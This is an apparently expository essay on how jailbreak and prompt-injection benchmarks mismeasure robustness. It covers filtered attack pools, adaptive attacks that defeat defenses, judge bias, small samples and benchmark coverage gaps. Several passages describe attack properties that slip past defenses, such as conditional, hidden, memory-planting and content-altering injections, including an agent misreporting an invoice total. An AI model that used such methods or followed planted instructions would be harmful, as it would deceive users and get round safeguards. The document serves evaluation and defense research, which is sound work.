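Even a perfect correction for filtering would only recover a model's score on the original pool of attacks. A real attacker isn't limited to that pool and can read the model's reply and change the attack until it works. The attacks in a filtered benchmark succeeded against other models and don't adapt to the new one, so the benchmark can only give a lower bound on the new model's vulnerability.

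The lower bound on an attacker's success is the share of goals that at least one attack achieves, not the attack success rate. Suppose a benchmark has ten attacks for each of ten harmful goals, and five of the 100 attacks succeed against a model, each on a different goal. The attack success rate is 5%, but someone who tried all ten attacks for each goal would achieve half of the goals. An attacker who can also adapt should do at least that well.

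Attacks adapted to a defense may succeed much more often than a fixed set. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, adapted their attacks to 12 recent defenses and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero.

### Why use fixed attacks at all?

Rerunning a fixed attack takes much less compute than searching for a new one. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) puts one widely used token-string search at 256,000 forward passes for each harmful request. A forward pass is one run of the network, and a model writing a reply needs about one per token. Testing a finished attack with a 500-token reply therefore takes about 500 passes, so the search needs roughly 500 times as many.

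A fixed set also gives every model the same number of tries, while separate searches often give different numbers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published comparison of two jailbreak methods with success rates of 89% and 31%. The method with the 89% rate drew 392 replies to each request, and a scoring model picked the one that looked most harmful for the judge to assess. The other method drew a single reply to its finished prompt. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, a set of 392 will contain at least one harmful reply 98% of the time. The 58-point gap is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

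Beyer and colleagues point out that repeated tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies and its errors are independent, a perfectly safe model would still count as broken on 98% of requests after 392 tries at each.

### How much do attack tests vary?

Beyer and colleagues ran one token-string search against Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmful requests. They varied details that papers often leave out, such as the chat template, the model's numerical precision and the tokens the search could use. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, except without a system prompt, when it fell to 47%. Each rate has a standard error of about four points, so chance could explain part of the 14-point range, but not the drop to 47%. In another test, on Llama 2 7B, mishandling a single whitespace token lowered the success rate from 91% to 63%.

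A fixed set of attacks removes the variation from searching for attacks. Evaluators must still choose a template, a system prompt and a judge, and the judge alone can change the results substantially. Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on about 5.3 million replies from 25 models under ten attacks. One judge was consistently stricter, by an amount that depended on the attack and the model. They report biases of up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models.

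They also reanalysed a comparison on 313 fixed prompts. According to an automated judge, OpenAI's o1 handled 87.5% of them safely and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 78.9%, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.004). With human labels, the figures were 92% and 90%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Small test sets add more uncertainty. A score near 50% on 150 attacks is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way. Beyer and colleagues concede that small sets make research affordable, and that 50 prompts were enough to show that one kind of adaptive attack nearly always works. But detecting a difference of a few points between two models takes a much larger set, and filtering usually makes the set smaller.

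### Three claims that a score might support

How much selection matters depends on which of these claims someone wants to make:

- This model fails these attacks.
- Model A is more robust than model B.
- This defense withstands attackers.

If an attack gets a harmful reply from a model, the flaw is real no matter how the benchmark's builders found the attack or whether they used reference models to select it. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this use of attacks as a kind of "existence proof".

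An attack should count as a success only if the reply is harmful, but filtering can favor requests whose answers are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities from a published test. Answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Most models will answer a harmless request, so a filter that keeps whatever "succeeds" on the reference models will tend to keep harmless requests.

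Selection does most harm to comparisons between models, because it lowers some models' scores more than others' and can reverse their order. Judges can add a bias of their own. If α is the true attack success rate, then on average

measured success rate = α × (share of real successes the judge counts) + (1 − α) × (share of failures it counts as successes)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge counts 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed ones as successes on the first model, but 76% and 16% on the second. Giving both models identical attacks doesn't fix this. Evaluators would have to check the judge against human labels separately for each model.

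A fixed set of attacks can show that a defense fails, but even without selection bias it can't show that the defense withstands attackers, because it contains only attacks that someone has already found.

Selection can also make a useless defense look effective when the defense protects one of the reference models. In the earlier example with 1,000 attack-defense pairs, the 200 pairs that beat model R had a 100% success rate on the run used to select them and 65% on a fresh run. If a developer turned on a defense that did nothing before the fresh run, the defense would appear to have stopped 35% of the attacks.

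Rerunning both versions removes that error but may leave another. Suppose a protective training method removes R's 100 particular weaknesses but creates 100 new ones among the 800 weak pairs. Over the whole pool, attacks still succeed 20% of the time. On the 200 selected pairs, the rate falls from 65% to about 37%, because those pairs include the old weaknesses but few of the new ones. Testing both versions on a random sample of the unfiltered pairs would show no overall improvement.

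### What do the benchmarks leave untested?

A defense can also do well because the benchmark lacks the kinds of attack it is bad at stopping. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, classified the attacks in nine benchmarks of indirect prompt injection by nine properties, each with two categories:

| Property | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | untrusted | trusted by the system |
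| Number of pieces | one | several that work together |
| Visibility to the user | visible | hidden |
| Readability | plain | needs decoding or translation |
| Trigger | none | acts only if a condition holds |
| Effect on the agent's memory or settings | none | lasting |
| Topic | unrelated to the user's task | related |
| Intended effect | changes which actions the agent takes | changes only the content |
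| User's task | disrupted | still completed |

These properties determine which defenses can work. For example, a defense that restricts which tools an agent may use can stop an unrequested payment, but it won't detect if the agent reports an invoice total of $50 instead of $500.

Most of the benchmarks concentrate on visible, plainly worded attacks that come in one piece, with no trigger and no lasting effect. Chang and colleagues then looked at two properties at a time and found that no benchmark covered 19 of the 144 possible combinations of categories (13%). Most of the uncovered combinations (15 of 19) pair two less common categories, although only 36 of the 144 combinations do.

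These counts are rough. A combination counts as covered if a single benchmark includes it, so coverage could look better than it is. On the other hand, Chang and colleagues classified LLMail-Inject mainly by its four scenarios, so they may have missed variety among its 208,095 emails. The counts still show that a large benchmark can be narrow.

Filtering could make a benchmark narrower still. For instance, if none of the reference models runs with long-term memory, attacks that plant an instruction in that memory can't succeed, and a filter will delete all of them. Builders could check for this by classifying the attacks before and after filtering.

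To see whether the gaps matter, Chang and colleagues took 40 attacks from AgentDojo, an older agent benchmark, and had a model rewrite them. The new versions acted only under a condition, stayed on the user's topic and changed only content. The target was GPT-5.6 Luna, alone and with each of four defenses:

| Defense | Original attacks | Rewritten attacks | User's task completed (rewritten) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
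| None | 0% | 17.5% | not listed here |
| CaMeL | 0% | 2.5% | 27.5% |
| MELON | 0% | 20% | not listed here |
| DeBERTa detector | 0% | 7.5% | 40% |
| PromptArmor | 0% | 7.5% | 90% |

The model had a perfect score on the original attacks with no defense, so those attacks couldn't show whether the defenses helped. The rewritten attacks could, but with 40 cases, the difference between 17.5% and 20% is one attack. Meta SecAlign 70B, which did much worse on contest emails than on older benchmarks, also went from 0% on the original attacks to 17.5% on the rewritten ones.

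Chang and colleagues accepted a rewritten attack if it had the requested properties, whether or not it succeeded, so the increase can't come from selecting successful attacks. It might come from the novelty of the rewritten attacks, since the models may have been trained on the public AgentDojo attacks. Rewriting the same attacks without changing their properties would test this explanation.

### Training on released attacks

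Once benchmark builders publish their attacks, developers can train models on them, and scores may then improve faster than robustness. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) looked for this in guardrails, separate models that screen prompts, by comparing their accuracy on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new, private ones. Every guardrail was less accurate on the private prompts. Nemotron-Safety-8B's accuracy fell from 64.8% to 24.1%, and that of Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, fell by 57.2 percentage points.

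Training on the public prompts would produce this pattern, but so would private prompts that are harder than the public ones. Testing a guardrail that predates the public datasets would help distinguish the two explanations.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research with its own experiments, found that fine-tuning older models on HarmBench lowered attack success almost as much on a new dataset with little overlap (by 26.1%) as on HarmBench itself (by 27.9%). But HarmBench is a list of harmful requests, which attack methods then disguise. Learning to refuse such requests may generalise better than learning to recognise the wording of finished attacks.

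Training a model against one type of attack can leave it vulnerable to others. R2D2's developers trained the model against an attack that searches for a string of tokens to make the reply begin with a set phrase. According to Beyer and colleagues, R2D2 also resists other attacks that aim for such phrases, but remains vulnerable to one in which a language model rewrites the whole prompt.

### What secrecy costs outside researchers

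Maple and colleagues keep the attacks in the MLCommons benchmark private. They publish each model's overall result, the scoring rules and the judge's measured error rates, but withhold the prompts, the code, the names of the specific attacks and the models that make up the judge. They also withhold each model's results by type of harm, because they can't yet give reliable margins of error for them. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can see the full evidence under controlled conditions, and a member organisation has already reviewed the attack code.

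Outsiders can't check the MLCommons attacks unless MLCommons gives them access, so they have to trust the scores. Penman could find the impossible access codes in Tensor Trust because its data is public. The secrecy is also incomplete, because the MLCommons attacks come from published papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. A developer can train on the originals without knowing which ones the benchmark uses.

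Dziemian and colleagues offer to run their full benchmark on request, so outsiders can get a score without seeing the attacks. But outsiders depend on the organisers to run the test and can't study the attacks that succeeded. The withheld attacks are also hard to include in research on coverage. Dziemian and colleagues released 95 of the benchmark's 2,679 attacks, and Chang and colleagues' annotated set has the same number from this competition.

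The companies that took part get more. Each receives the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, while the British and American government AI institutes receive everything. Anthropic's share includes the 548 attacks on the Claude models and Kimi K2, about a fifth of the benchmark's 2,679. The attacks are shared to support robustness research, which could include training. If a company does train on these attacks, its next model will have an advantage on the benchmark over models from developers that never saw them.

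Builders can also replace the attacks regularly by rerunning an automated pipeline, as Zhang and colleagues propose, or by holding new contests. Beyer and colleagues suggest releasing a new held-out set about once a quarter. Training on old attacks then helps less, but researchers can't compare a defense tested in spring with one tested in autumn unless they rerun the older one. By then, its developer may have withdrawn the model it ran on. Each edition also needs a new round of selection, usually with newer reference models, so the bias may affect different models each time. Publishing old attacks once a new edition replaces them would let outsiders check past scores, although attacks that still work on widely used models might have to stay private for longer.
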